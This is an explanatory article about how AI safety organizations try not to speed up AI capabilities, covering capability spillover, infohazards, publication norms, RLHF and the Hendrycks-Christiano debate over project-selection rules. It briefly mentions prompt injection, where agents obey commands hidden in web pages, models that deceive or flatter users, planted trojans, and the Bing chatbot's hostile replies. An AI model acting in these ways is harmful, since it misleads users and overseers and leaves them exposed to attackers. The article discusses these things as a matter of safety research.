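# How AI safety organizations try to avoid advancing AI capabilities

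## Why safety organizations worry about speeding up AI

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) divides it into four areas: making systems withstand attacks and unusual situations, monitoring them for misuse and hidden behavior, making their goals less dangerous, and reducing risks in the institutions around them. Much of this work uses the same neural networks that AI companies are trying to make more powerful, and a good deal of it produces knowledge that helps with both safety and capabilities. Some safety organizations have therefore adopted rules about what to study, share and build, so that their research does not speed up the development of the systems they fear.

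Safety organizations worry about advancing general capabilities, which are abilities useful across many tasks, such as reasoning, planning, prediction and efficiency. The term excludes skill in a single application, such as climate modeling. Researchers can sometimes raise a model's score on a safety test by making the model more capable overall. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the resulting gain in general capabilities a "capabilities externality". A plainer name for this unintended gain from safety research is capability spillover.

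A more capable model avoids some mistakes, but it is not necessarily safer. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a section of Dan Hendrycks's online textbook, says that a language model that reasons better may be better at avoiding harmful answers and also better at deceiving people.

### Why speed matters

Safety organizations worry about speed because advanced AI might cause a catastrophe that nobody can undo. Some people think it poses an existential risk, meaning one that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential, for example through weapons or systems that escape human control. Engineers learn a lot from accidents with ordinary technologies, but here they would need safety methods that work before the dangerous system exists, so it matters a great deal which is developed first.

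A project can advance safety research and still leave the world less prepared for dangerous AI if it speeds up AI development by more. Suppose safety researchers need ten more years and dangerous AI is twelve years away. A project that saves the researchers one year but brings dangerous AI four years closer would leave them one year short instead of two years ahead.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which considers what happens when AI systems take over AI research, describes two more ways faster progress could cause harm. Offensive capabilities could arrive before the defenses and safeguards needed to counter them. Human institutions may also fail to keep pace with AI, so rushed officials might impose restrictions that are too broad or unenforceable. The paper also says that rapid progress could instead push governments to reform, and that better AI forecasting could help people adapt.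 Hendrycks and Mazeika raise an engineering concern, citing an estimate from a report for the US Department of Defense that about 75% of the decisions critical to a system's safety occur early in its development. Adding safety features near the end costs more and is sometimes not feasible.

These arguments all assume that extra time leads to useful safety work. If researchers can learn little about dangerous AI until they can study something close to it, delay helps less than it seems to. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that researchers can study plenty of neglected problems on existing models, and that the rest of the field will build stronger models without help from safety researchers.

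### Three routes from safety research to stronger AI

Safety research speeds up AI most directly when developers adopt one of its techniques unchanged. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward outputs that people rate highly, and people tend to prefer smarter answers. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on learning from specialized feedback, warns that better reward modeling, the part of RLHF that predicts human ratings, "may lead to further capabilities gains".

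A safety result can also supply an insight that other people build on. The best-documented case comes from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behavior by its internal parts. A transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Components called attention heads let it use information from earlier tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022), a paper from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes attention heads that work together to continue a repeated pattern.

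Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and, some lines later, "Harry" again. A head in an early layer tags each token with the token before it, so "Potter" carries the tag "Harry". A head in a later layer, the induction head, attends to the token whose tag matches the current one, in this case "Potter", and makes the model more likely to write it next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the discovery a landmark, and notes that these heads emerge during training just as models become sharply better at learning from the text they are given. The explanation also held up in a fairly demanding test by researchers at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, who found the same heads in their own small models. They replaced an induction head's attention with a simple version of the matching rule, and this recovered about 65% of the performance lost when the head is removed.

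By the end of 2022, people designing rivals to the transformer were using the finding. A transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length. State space models avoid this by keeping a running summary, but they had performed worse on language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao, Saab and colleagues (2022) investigated why. One of their two small tests was an induction-head task, in which a model must recall the token that followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. Attention scored 100%, while two existing state space designs scored 35.6% and 6.8%, where random guessing gives 5%. The researchers then designed a new layer, H3, to overcome this weakness. It scored 100%, and they reported that the same understanding led to better results on a real language benchmark.

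In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) mention two capability papers for which the induction-heads work was a core motivation, and say that the researchers behind both papers confirmed this. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, an online post about H3, describes the same influence on H3 and on Hyena, a later design that builds on H3.

The third route is a tool that makes experiments faster or cheaper, and induction heads are again the example. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) used an induction-heads task to try out another state space design. They trained tiny two-layer models on sequences of 256 tokens and tested them on sequences of up to 1,048,576. In a related task, associative recall, a model must remember which value goes with which key. According to *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025), this task became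 popular because it lets researchers assess promising architectures at relatively low cost. A team that can reject a bad design after training a toy model saves the cost of training a large one. Hobbhahn and Chan expect better interpretability tools to save even more, because developers who could reliably detect whether a network had learned a given concept could adjust its training and check the result much faster.

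It is less clear how much any of this has sped up AI. Hobbhahn and Chan judged in 2023 that work on interpreting particular networks had caused very few capability gains beyond the two cases they cite, because most advances had come from broad insights plus trial and error. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* suggests that H3 and Hyena would probably not bring advanced AI much closer. By contrast, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) counts H3 among many clear cases in which interpretability improved models, going back to 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of analyzing image networks to find a state-of-the-art classifier. These judgments conflict less than they seem to, since a better state space model may not improve the most capable systems at all. The small effect so far is only limited reassurance, because Hobbhahn and Chan suspect that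 interpretability helps capabilities roughly in proportion to how much it helps safety. If so, the effect was small mostly because the field was immature.

It is also unclear whether restraint by a few safety researchers could change the pace of a much larger field. Two commenters on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* guessed that it could. One thought publishing norms might change the speed of capability progress by something on the order of 10%. The other agreed that such norms could matter a good deal, but expected them to slow interpretability too and thought the tradeoff was a bad one.

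### Differential technological development

Most responses to this problem rest on an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *Existential Risks* (2002), many years before the current generation of AI. He argued that preventing the development of a technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible, because the world has many independent powers and no ban can be fully enforced. An imperfect ban is good enough for some technologies, but a single breach could end humanity if the technology is a weapon that copies itself in the wild. People can still influence how fast various technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore recommended "differential technological development": slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that make other technologies less hazardous. In biotechnology, this would mean promoting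 vaccines and antiviral drugs while delaying biological weapons.

In the same passage, Bostrom named superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as a technology worth getting early. He wrote that humanity must face its dangers at some point anyway, whereas its help could reduce other dangers. For instance, it could advise on policy and shorten the period between the first dangerous nanotechnology and an adequate defense. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

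Safety organizations that want to avoid speeding up AI have kept Bostrom's method but dropped this application of it. The disagreement is about whether the danger from superintelligence depends on when it arrives. If the danger is the same in any decade, delay achieves little and Bostrom's ordering looks sensible. If more years of safety research would reduce the danger, delay has value, but that value has to be weighed against more years of exposure to other risks that superintelligence might have helped reduce.

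Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the idea within AI. They write that while other researchers advance general capabilities, safety researchers can improve safety "differentially", so that it improves relative to capabilities. This is what people in the field usually mean by differential progress. Because the standard is relative, it doesn't specify how much a good safety project may advance capabilities.

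### What "infohazard" means

The usual term for knowledge that is dangerous to spread, "information hazard", also comes from Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and thereby causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The short form, "infohazard", now has two meanings. It can refer to information that hurts the person who learns it, as when a dying woman hears that her son is dead, or to information that endangers people at large if it spreads or falls into the wrong hands. AI safety organizations nearly always mean the second, and they narrow it further, to information that would speed the development of dangerous AI.

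The nearest match in Bostrom's own catalogue is the "development hazard", where progress in a field of knowledge leads to new powers that have bad consequences. This can happen without an enemy or ill intent. His example is the physicists whose basic research on particles and quanta laid the foundations for the atomic bomb. Many of them had entered the profession for the joy of discovery.

Two of Bostrom's other categories help explain why some organizations guard more than their code and data. With an "idea hazard", the general idea is enough to cause harm, since a competent developer can work out the details, and even a demonstration that something is possible may be valuable. With an "attention hazard", the idea is already public and the harm comes from drawing attention to it, so a safety group might do damage just by announcing which line of research it finds alarmingly promising. Concealment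 is also risky, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is worth having. Bostrom catalogued these harms but did not try to settle how common they are or how they compare with the benefits of openness.

### Four kinds of norm

The rules that safety organizations and researchers have adopted fall into four kinds, which act at different stages of a project.

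In project screening, an organization or funder asks whether a proposed project would help safety more than general capabilities, and turns it down if not. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, is most closely associated with this approach. Screening can block all three routes of spillover because nobody develops the technique, insight or tool. Its weakness is that nobody knows beforehand what a project will find. Hobbhahn and Chan point out that a few findings have disproportionately large effects on both safety and capabilities, so a string of harmless projects is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless.

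Researchers use personal rules of thumb when they have to decide alone, for example while choosing a topic, halfway through an experiment that has unexpectedly made a model better, or while drafting a blog post. Some of these rules are very simple. Hobbhahn and Chan advise people who are unsure to ask someone more senior, and tell beginners without a mentor not to worry much about a first project.

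Some safety organizations limit who hears about their work, both during a project and after it produces results. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that long focused on the theory of aligning AI with human aims, made nondisclosure its default in 2018. Conjecture, an AI safety startup led by Connor Leahy, labels each project secret, private or public at the outset. Deciding early matters because publication is very hard to reverse. Readers keep copies, and someone who remembers a method can rebuild it. Secrecy can keep an insight or a tool from outsiders, but it does not stop the organization itself from using it to build stronger models.

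Frontier restraint is a policy or promise not to build, release or publicize systems more capable than the best existing models. Few safety groups could train such a system, so the norm matters mainly for companies that both do safety research and develop leading models. Anthropic is the chief example. Commenters on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* disagreed about whether Anthropic's interpretability team feels pressure to help with the company's capability work.

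## What counts as advancing capabilities

All four kinds of norm discourage advancing general capabilities, so the people who apply them need a way to tell when research does that. Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside offered a definition in 2022, in a series of online posts about practical safety research. It is a list of nineteen items, left open for similar abilities, which fall roughly into five groups:

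- Modeling the world: general prediction, classification, state estimation (working out the present condition of something from incomplete signals), generation and data compression.
- Learning at lower cost: supervised and self-supervised learning, optimization, efficiency and scalability.
- Acting: reasoning, planning, making decisions in sequence, pursuing open-ended goals and using the internet.
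- Serving users: carrying out clear instructions, helpfulness and informativeness.
- Improving AI: doing research, and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to build better versions of itself.

Hendrycks later contrasted these abilities with honesty, transparency and an aversion to power, which a model can have more of without becoming any smarter.

### More able or more valuable

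Hendrycks and Woodside accept that a safety method can make a model worth more money without making it more capable. Companies are more likely to deploy a system that people regard as safe, so even pure safety research could bring dangerous AI closer by making AI more profitable. Hendrycks and Woodside leave this effect out of their definition because they think it is very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. They also think the same reasoning would count against merely discussing existential risk, since that draws attention and perhaps investment to AI. They don't consider that a good reason to give up on safety or keep it secret.

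Paul Christiano, who led early work on RLHF at OpenAI, objected in an online exchange with Hendrycks. He argued that unreliability keeps AI out of many uses, so any robustness research that works on real systems makes products more valuable. He said honesty research has the same effect, because models that confidently state falsehoods are a major obstacle for a company like Google. He expected many kinds of safety progress to make AI more valuable, because they fix problems that people already care about. He also complained that people seemed to use "capabilities" to mean anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term, a definition he found too fuzzy for the argument that relied on it.

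Hendrycks replied that he does not equate the two. He wrote that general capabilities are measurable and are a dominant factor in AI development. If any bad side effect counted, people could argue for defunding many kinds of useful safety work. His example was accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. It is the main measure of general capability in computer vision because it predicts performance on many other tasks. On this view, a method that leaves ImageNet accuracy unchanged has not advanced general capabilities in vision, even if customers would pay for it. The classification can change. If robustness research became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, many capabilities researchers would take it up, and Hendrycks thinks safety researchers should then work on something else.

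Measurability is an advantage in a rule that many people have to apply. The claim that commercial value matters much less is harder to accept, and Hendrycks's own main example counts against it. He blames an alignment team at OpenAI for hastening dangerous AI with InstructGPT, a model tuned to follow instructions, because it helped ChatGPT arrive far earlier. This made Google more competitive and sent billions of dollars into AI, so the harm he describes came through the market. His list covers the case only because it includes helpfulness and carrying out instructions, which are among the abilities closest to commercial value.

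### Splitting truthfulness

Hendrycks and Woodside divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty, and they count accuracy as a capability, so work on making a model more truthful can also make it more capable. An accurate model has correct beliefs about the world. A calibrated model reports the right degree of confidence, so about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. An honest model reports what it internally represents as true. For example, if a model represents Sydney as the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney" when asked, it is honest but inaccurate. If it represents Canberra as the capital but answers "Sydney" because the user seems to expect that, it is dishonest, and more training in geography won't help.

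Accuracy counts as a capability because a model trained to find the truth as effectively as possible would amount to a general research system, which people would probably use for capabilities research. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore recommend working on honesty instead. They saw little evidence that honesty improves by default as models become more capable, and they thought a model might have more incentive to be dishonest if it were better at it.

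Researchers can again confuse better calibration with greater capability when they measure their results. The Brier score, a common measure of probability forecasts, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if not), so lower is better. A model that gives its answers 50% confidence and gets half of them right scores 0.25, while one that gives 90% confidence and gets 90% right scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, and the second scores better only because it is more accurate. For this reason, Hendrycks and Woodside advise against using the Brier score as the main measure of calibration.

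Honesty research may also advance capabilities. Lie detection could uncover hidden knowledge in a model, which might let developers draw more advanced behavior out of it. Separating honesty from knowledge also doesn't answer Christiano's objection, since a model that admits uncertainty is a better product even if it knows nothing new.

### RLHF

RLHF usually starts with a language model that has learned to predict text. People write examples of good answers, and developers train the model to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning. People then compare pairs of the model's answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r* that reflects those choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))), so if A scores one point higher than B, there is a 73% chance that the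 person prefers A. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for becoming too different from the starting model.

This procedure isn't specific to safety. It can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests or to write working code, depending on what raters reward. Hendrycks and Woodside would rather teach models about enduring human values, such as wellbeing and impartiality, than about which summaries raters prefer.

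*Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) explains why Christiano developed RLHF. The simplest plausible ways to align AI rely on people to evaluate what a model does, and he wanted to get a basic version working before he took on harder cases, where people cannot judge the results well. His first project at OpenAI began in 2017 with simple tasks. His colleagues finished a version for language models in 2019, and others then put the method into production as InstructGPT.

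ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, drew on another project with a safety rationale. *What just happened?*, a 2026 history by a former OpenAI researcher, traces much of ChatGPT's code to WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. The researcher remembers John Schulman, who worked on WebGPT, presenting it as alignment work, roughly because a model that could look things up would be more honest. In Hendrycks and Woodside's terms, looking things up improves accuracy rather than honesty, and they explicitly list internet access as a capability.

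Christiano thinks RLHF did little to speed up AI. He argues that training models to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that ChatGPT became popular because it was a conversational assistant, was easy to try, and reached a public that hadn't noticed how good language models had become. His "wild" guess is that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including some early language-model training, brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

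In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, estimated that ChatGPT had the effect of about $10 billion in extra AI investment, and credited at least half of its impact to RLHF. Christiano called the figure unreasonable until he learned that Habryka defined AI investment broadly enough to total $200 billion to $500 billion a year. $10 billion is 2% to 5% of that, which Christiano was willing to accept. He estimated that never releasing ChatGPT would have caused a delay of one to four weeks, while Habryka thought it would have been closer to eight to sixteen. Both were guessing, and their estimates covered the whole product launch, of which RLHF was only one part.

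There is little evidence about the technique itself. OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. *What just happened?* treats the larger model as one that had already had supervised fine-tuning. If so, the result is hard to reconcile with Christiano's claim about imitation. Christiano instead points to two later OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which had supervised fine-tuning, and text-davinci-003, which had RLHF. He had seen only modest differences between them. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF either. Commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* noted that the earlier model had also learned from answers that human reviewers rated highly, and that the two models may have had different training data.

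In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, gave users hostile and erratic answers, which became a third piece of evidence. Christiano's critics treated it as an example of a chatbot without RLHF, but in the comments, the belief that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF rested on an outsider's guess. If the guess is right, two models can perform about equally well on ordinary tasks and still differ greatly in how risky they are for a company to release.

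Christiano also argues that somebody else would have developed RLHF before long, and names Schulman as a likely candidate. Habryka answered that Schulman had safety motives too. *What just happened?* makes the same point about the whole field, arguing that the main people who might have done it instead were also safety-minded researchers, who excused their own work by saying that somebody else would do it. That is a good reply for the leading safety-minded teams, but it doesn't settle how long a purely commercial team would have taken.

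Another defense is that holding RLHF back would have created an "overhang", meaning that people would have underestimated AI for longer and progress would have been more abrupt once they caught up. The history responds that earlier work normally lets people do more later. It adds that safety researchers have used overhang arguments to justify speeding up so many inputs to AI that hardly anything remains to slow progress afterward.

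RLHF may have mattered more because it gave safety researchers a reason to want stronger models. Geoffrey Irving, who started OpenAI's larger effort to apply RLHF to language models, recalled that the team struggled to get models to follow instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger". Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, justified scaling up to GPT-2 and GPT-3 partly as a way to help alignment research. Christiano thinks the better argument that safety-minded people did harm is that they helped train language models. That work would not count as capability spillover, because they made the models stronger on purpose.

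Whether RLHF counts as an advance depends on the definition. People preferred the small InstructGPT model to GPT-3, but that doesn't mean it knew more, and much of what RLHF does is make existing abilities easier to use. RLHF still counts under Hendrycks and Woodside's list, which includes helpfulness and instruction-following. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) counts much more work as advancing capabilities. He argues that developers can easily repurpose techniques for building safe systems to build less safe ones, and that much alignment work therefore speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities, whatever its purpose.

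### Adversarial robustness

An adversarial attack is an input designed to make a model fail, such as a photograph with tiny changes that cause a classifier to mislabel it. The standard defense, adversarial training, adds such attacks to the training data. Hendrycks and Woodside judged in 2022 that nearly all robustness methods for image models did not improve accuracy on ordinary images, and that adversarial training made it dramatically worse. Under their definition, adversarial training is therefore one of the clearest examples of research that does not advance capabilities.

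The results for text were less clear. Training on automated attacks did little for general ability, but training on tricky examples written by people seemed to improve it. This is probably because a person trying to fool a language model writes something that takes real understanding to answer, whereas an automated attack often exploits a quirk of one network. So even when two projects have the same aim and nearly the same method, one can advance capabilities while the other doesn't.

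For chatbots and agents, the main attacks are now jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) looked for training methods that reduce both in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They rejected any method that significantly lowered a small model's scores on knowledge, math or following instructions. This check detects lost capability, but it would not screen out a method that also advanced capabilities, because it allows scores to rise.

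Christiano's objection is especially strong for prompt injection. An agent that obeys commands hidden in a web page is a bad choice for managing someone's email or bank account. A reliable fix would make such uses much less risky, and so more profitable, without improving the model's reasoning.

### Agents that automate safety research

"Researching" is on Hendrycks and Woodside's list, and in 2026 safety teams were building AI agents to do exactly that. At Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents a problem that stands in for humans supervising AI smarter than themselves: train a strong model using only the error-prone labels of a weaker one. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered,

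(new model − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak teacher),

so 0 means no better than the teacher and 1 means the bad labels did no harm. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

The problem comes from alignment research, but the agents improved models' accuracy at judging chat answers. Their best method also worked on judging math solutions and code. Under the truthfulness split, this is a capability gain. It may not be large, since another of the agents' top methods gave no clear improvement when the team tried it on a production model.

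The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues had more plainly safety-related targets, including deception, jailbreaks and the habit of agreeing with users. Five agents at a time read the literature, proposed training methods, wrote the code, trained a small model for about 30 minutes per attempt and shared their results. They reduced all ten problems they worked on. Human researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the problems, and the agents' best methods beat the best human idea on those seven, although the researchers had no chance to revise theirs. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Training on this data raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model.

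This work counts as safety research only because of its targets and scoring. An agent that can search the literature, write training code and improve results on a safety benchmark could do the same with a reasoning benchmark. *ReSI* (2026), which applies automated research to model safety, describes automated alignment researchers as using the same process as general systems that carry out AI research from literature review to final report. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark took Wen and colleagues' result as a sign that machines will learn to improve their own performance on an ever-growing set of tasks. Anthropic announced in *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* that it was releasing the software that runs Chen and colleagues' agents so that others could align their own models. If other developers use the software to advance capabilities,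 this is spillover by the tool route.

A definition of advancing capabilities that covers only the model being repaired will miss gains in the agent making the repairs. Hendrycks and Woodside faced a version of this problem in 2022, when they proposed building AI systems to do research in moral philosophy. They advised applying existing research ability without advancing it. By that standard, using an existing Claude model to work on jailbreaks is acceptable, but training a model to be a better researcher is not. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) does train agents to be better researchers, for safety reasons. It uses reinforcement learning to make them work and communicate better with people, which it describes as likely safer than leaving them to work alone, and it presents the result as a step toward agents that are both more capable and more aligned.

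The same research skill may also help capabilities more than it helps safety. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that capabilities researchers can usually measure what they want, so they can train a model, test it and try again. Alignment researchers cannot safely give a dangerous model the chance to do serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, and people make systematic errors when they judge it. Chen and colleagues share part of this worry. They chose failures that existing benchmarks could measure, and warn that alignment could improve more slowly than capability on harder ones, which may appear only over days of work.

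## Rules for choosing projects that help safety more than capabilities

Even people who agree on what counts as a capability can disagree about how much spillover to accept. Researchers have proposed three rules for choosing between safety projects:

- Minimal spillover: consider only projects that add as little as possible to general capabilities, then choose the most useful of those.
- Best ratio: choose the project with the most safety progress per unit of capability progress.
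- Net benefit: put a price on spillover, subtract it from the safety gain, and choose the project with the most left over.

Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to improve the ratio of safety to capabilities, and suggest minimal spillover into capabilities as a more cautious rule. They reason that safety research should improve safety more than ordinary progress would have anyway. Christiano defended the net-benefit rule in an online exchange with Hendrycks.

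### Christiano's formula

Christiano suggested judging a project roughly like this:

value = safety progress − X × (acceleration of timelines)

In AI safety, "timelines" means how long it will take to develop AI powerful enough to be dangerous, so the last term is how much sooner a project makes that happen. X is the amount of safety progress needed to offset one unit of acceleration.

Christiano thinks the safety term should measure how safe AI systems are at a given level of capability, so a project that only makes models smarter adds nothing to it. He accepts that a smarter model is less likely to crash a car or to start a war by misreading the strategic situation, but he considers such errors a small part of the danger.

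Christiano's formula covers more than spillover. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention the worry that safety work could create a false sense of safety and lead companies to deploy models earlier. Christiano's formula would count this against a project if it sped up AI development. The minimal-spillover and ratio rules would not, because they count only gains in general capabilities.

Christiano illustrated the disagreement with two projects, in which each unit of progress takes about the same amount of labor to discover. Project A yields 1 unit of safety and no capabilities, while Project B yields 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities. Someone following the minimal-spillover rule picks A because it has no spillover. Someone following the ratio rule also picks A, because its ratio of safety to capabilities is 1 divided by 0, which is better than any finite ratio, including B's ratio of 10.

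For the net-benefit rule, suppose that one unit of capabilities causes one unit of acceleration. A is then worth 1 and B is worth 10 − X, so B is better whenever X is below 9. If X is 3, B is worth seven times as much as A. If X is 12, B is worth −2, and doing nothing would be better than B.

The ratio rule ignores size, so a project that produced a thousandth of a unit of safety and no spillover would beat B. But when Hendrycks and Mazeika write about improving the "balance" between safety and capabilities, they could mean the totals for the whole field. Suppose the field has so far produced 100 units of safety and 1,000 of capabilities, a ratio of 0.100. Project A raises this to 0.101 and project B raises it to about 0.110, so B is better by this measure. B would remain the better choice until the field had about nine times as much safety as capabilities. People who care about the overall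 balance should therefore not rank projects by their individual ratios.

A project's own ratio is still useful, but only as the value of X above which the project does more harm than good. For B, that value is 10.

### Why people disagree about X

X is easiest to work out if all that matters is whether safety research finishes before dangerous AI arrives. In that case, X is 1 when both terms are in years, so a project that saves one year of safety research but makes dangerous AI arrive four years sooner is worth 1 − 4 = −3 years.

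Most people think other things matter besides who finishes first. X is higher for someone who expects extra time to bring other benefits, such as better laws or more careful institutions. It is lower for someone who, like Bostrom in 2002, expects advanced AI to reduce other dangers, and it could be negative if those dangers are serious enough.

X can also change as people learn more. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that people should try hard to gain the ability to restrain AI development when safety requires it, and that even temporary success could make a significant difference. This suggests a fairly high X. But it also argues that supporters of restraint should acknowledge the tradeoffs, since new evidence about alignment or the wider situation could make the available forms of restraint not worth pursuing.

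### Hendrycks's argument for a stricter rule

In the exchange with Christiano, Hendrycks wrote that the underlying goal is to improve the ratio of safety to capabilities, rather than to avoid spillover, but that researchers should not use the ratio to make decisions. He was drawing on a distinction in moral philosophy between a criterion of rightness, which settles what makes an action right, and a decision procedure, which people use to choose what to do. Similarly, the purpose of speed limits is to prevent accidents, but the law sets a specific limit because drivers would often misjudge what speed was safe.

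His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A good safety project improves the ratio of safety to capabilities.
2. Researchers are very uncertain about how a project will affect that ratio.
3. They have strong incentives to make models more capable, so motivated reasoning will bias their estimates.
4. Competition between developers adds to the pressure.
5. Researchers can measure spillover, and there is plenty of valuable work with very little of it.
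6. They will therefore do more good by aiming for minimal spillover than by trying to estimate the ratio.

Hendrycks added that the rule has to work for many researchers. He conceded that he might just be particularly risk-averse, and that people would not always meet the standard.

Christiano replied that the discussion should be quantitative, and that he had not seen reasonable rough calculations to support so much emphasis on spillover. He compared the strict rule to deontology, the view that some moral rules hold even when breaking them would have better consequences. He thought most of the good arguments for deontology didn't apply here.

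Christiano is right that the goal is net benefit. Project B does ten times as much for safety as project A, and the ratio doesn't count this difference, so it can't be the ultimate standard. But Hendrycks could accept that goal and still argue that researchers estimate net benefit so badly that they would do better with a simpler rule.

Uncertainty alone is a weak reason for such a rule, because researchers can underestimate a project's safety benefits as easily as its spillover. Uncertainty matters more when the possible harm is lopsided. Suppose X is equally likely to be 2 or 20. Its average is 11, so B is worth −1 on average and A is the better choice, even though B has a 50% chance of being far better. Christiano asked for this kind of calculation, but nobody has good evidence for the numbers that go into it.

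Motivated reasoning gives Hendrycks a stronger argument. Suppose a project would really yield 3 units of safety and 1 of acceleration, and X is 5. Its value is 3 − 5 = −2, so nobody should do it. A researcher who likes the project might double the estimated safety gain and halve the estimated acceleration, which gives 6 − 2.5 = 3.5. Neither error is outlandish, but together they make a harmful project look worthwhile.

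A strict rule leaves less room for this but doesn't remove it, because people can still argue about what counts as a capability, as they did with RLHF, or decide that a spillover is small enough to ignore. Both men also had a stake in the outcome. Christiano had developed RLHF, which a strict rule would have discouraged, while Hendrycks had worked on robustness and anomaly detection (spotting unusual inputs or behavior), which a strict rule favors.

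Hendrycks and Mazeika consider a research team that wants to build powerful AI before anyone else because it believes its motives are the purest. They think it highly doubtful that a team could reliably keep a large lead. Even if it could, they say, putting more resources into safety research might reduce the risk more.

Christiano was also unpersuaded by OpenAI's and Anthropic's arguments for advancing capabilities in order to study safety problems sooner. He was more sympathetic to a rule against deliberately advancing capabilities than to one against spillover in general, because deliberate work speeds up AI more and safety researchers can usually wait. Much of the apparent value of studying a stronger model today comes from being the first to find the easy results, which can still be found after other people build the model. Under a permanent ban on spillover, however, nobody would ever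 find the easy results in many areas.

A ban on advancing capabilities would rule out more safety work if capabilities were defined more broadly. Hendrycks listed most adversarial robustness research, transparency, anomaly detection and work on trojans (hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model) as areas with no spillover into capabilities. Christiano, who counted gains in commercial value as spillover, concluded that the strict rule would sacrifice realistic approaches to safety for small delays in AI progress, which he considered clearly a bad trade. Hendrycks's narrower definition would allow much of that work, so the rule would hinder safety research less than Christiano feared, though it would still rule out reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

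Hendrycks's point about large numbers of researchers also depends on how well they judge the effects of their work. A thousand copies of project B are better than a thousand copies of project A if X is below 9 in every case. A growing number of researchers is a reason for a strict rule if newcomers judge those effects less accurately, or if they copy senior colleagues' exceptions without having the same reasons. That seems plausible, but neither man offered evidence for it.

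### How much speed is at stake

Christiano roughly estimated that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about spillover, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He started from a guess that 10% more people working directly on capabilities would speed it up by only about 3%. Extra researchers often work on the same problems, and progress also depends on computing power, which they don't supply. Safety researchers should have a smaller effect because they aren't trying to speed up progress.

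Someone else in the exchange objected that safety researchers have some of the most valuable ideas in the field, citing RLHF. Christiano answered that capabilities researchers also have plenty of clever ideas, and that the field consistently overrates such ideas compared with spending money on bigger models. He said his estimate was a rough argument from general principles and that people should look at the facts of each case.

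A commenter in the discussion of whether to publish interpretability research made a much larger guess, about 10%, for publication norms. That guess depends on many people following the norms and on the work they hold back being unusually useful to AI developers. The commenter thought interpretability was useful in this way, and said that anyone trying to build advanced AI as fast as possible would want to do a good amount of it. Another participant doubted this, arguing that improving training is hard even for the many people who are trying, so researchers with other aims are unlikely to do it by accident.

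The gap between the estimates is large. If dangerous AI would otherwise take ten years, 1% faster progress brings it about five weeks closer, and 10% faster progress brings it about eleven months closer. The estimates also measure different things. Christiano's covers all the speedup that safety researchers would cause if they ignored spillover, which is the most that norms binding only those researchers could prevent. For both figures to be right, the norms would also have to influence capabilities researchers, or safety researchers would have to make up far more than a tenth of the field.

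The commenter also guessed that a 10% change in speed might raise or lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how dangerous one thinks AI is. If the effect is proportional, a 1% change would shift it by 0.01 to 0.1 points. Combining this with Christiano's figure roughly suggests that a tenth of the field could ignore spillover entirely and still do more good than harm, provided its safety work lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.1 points.

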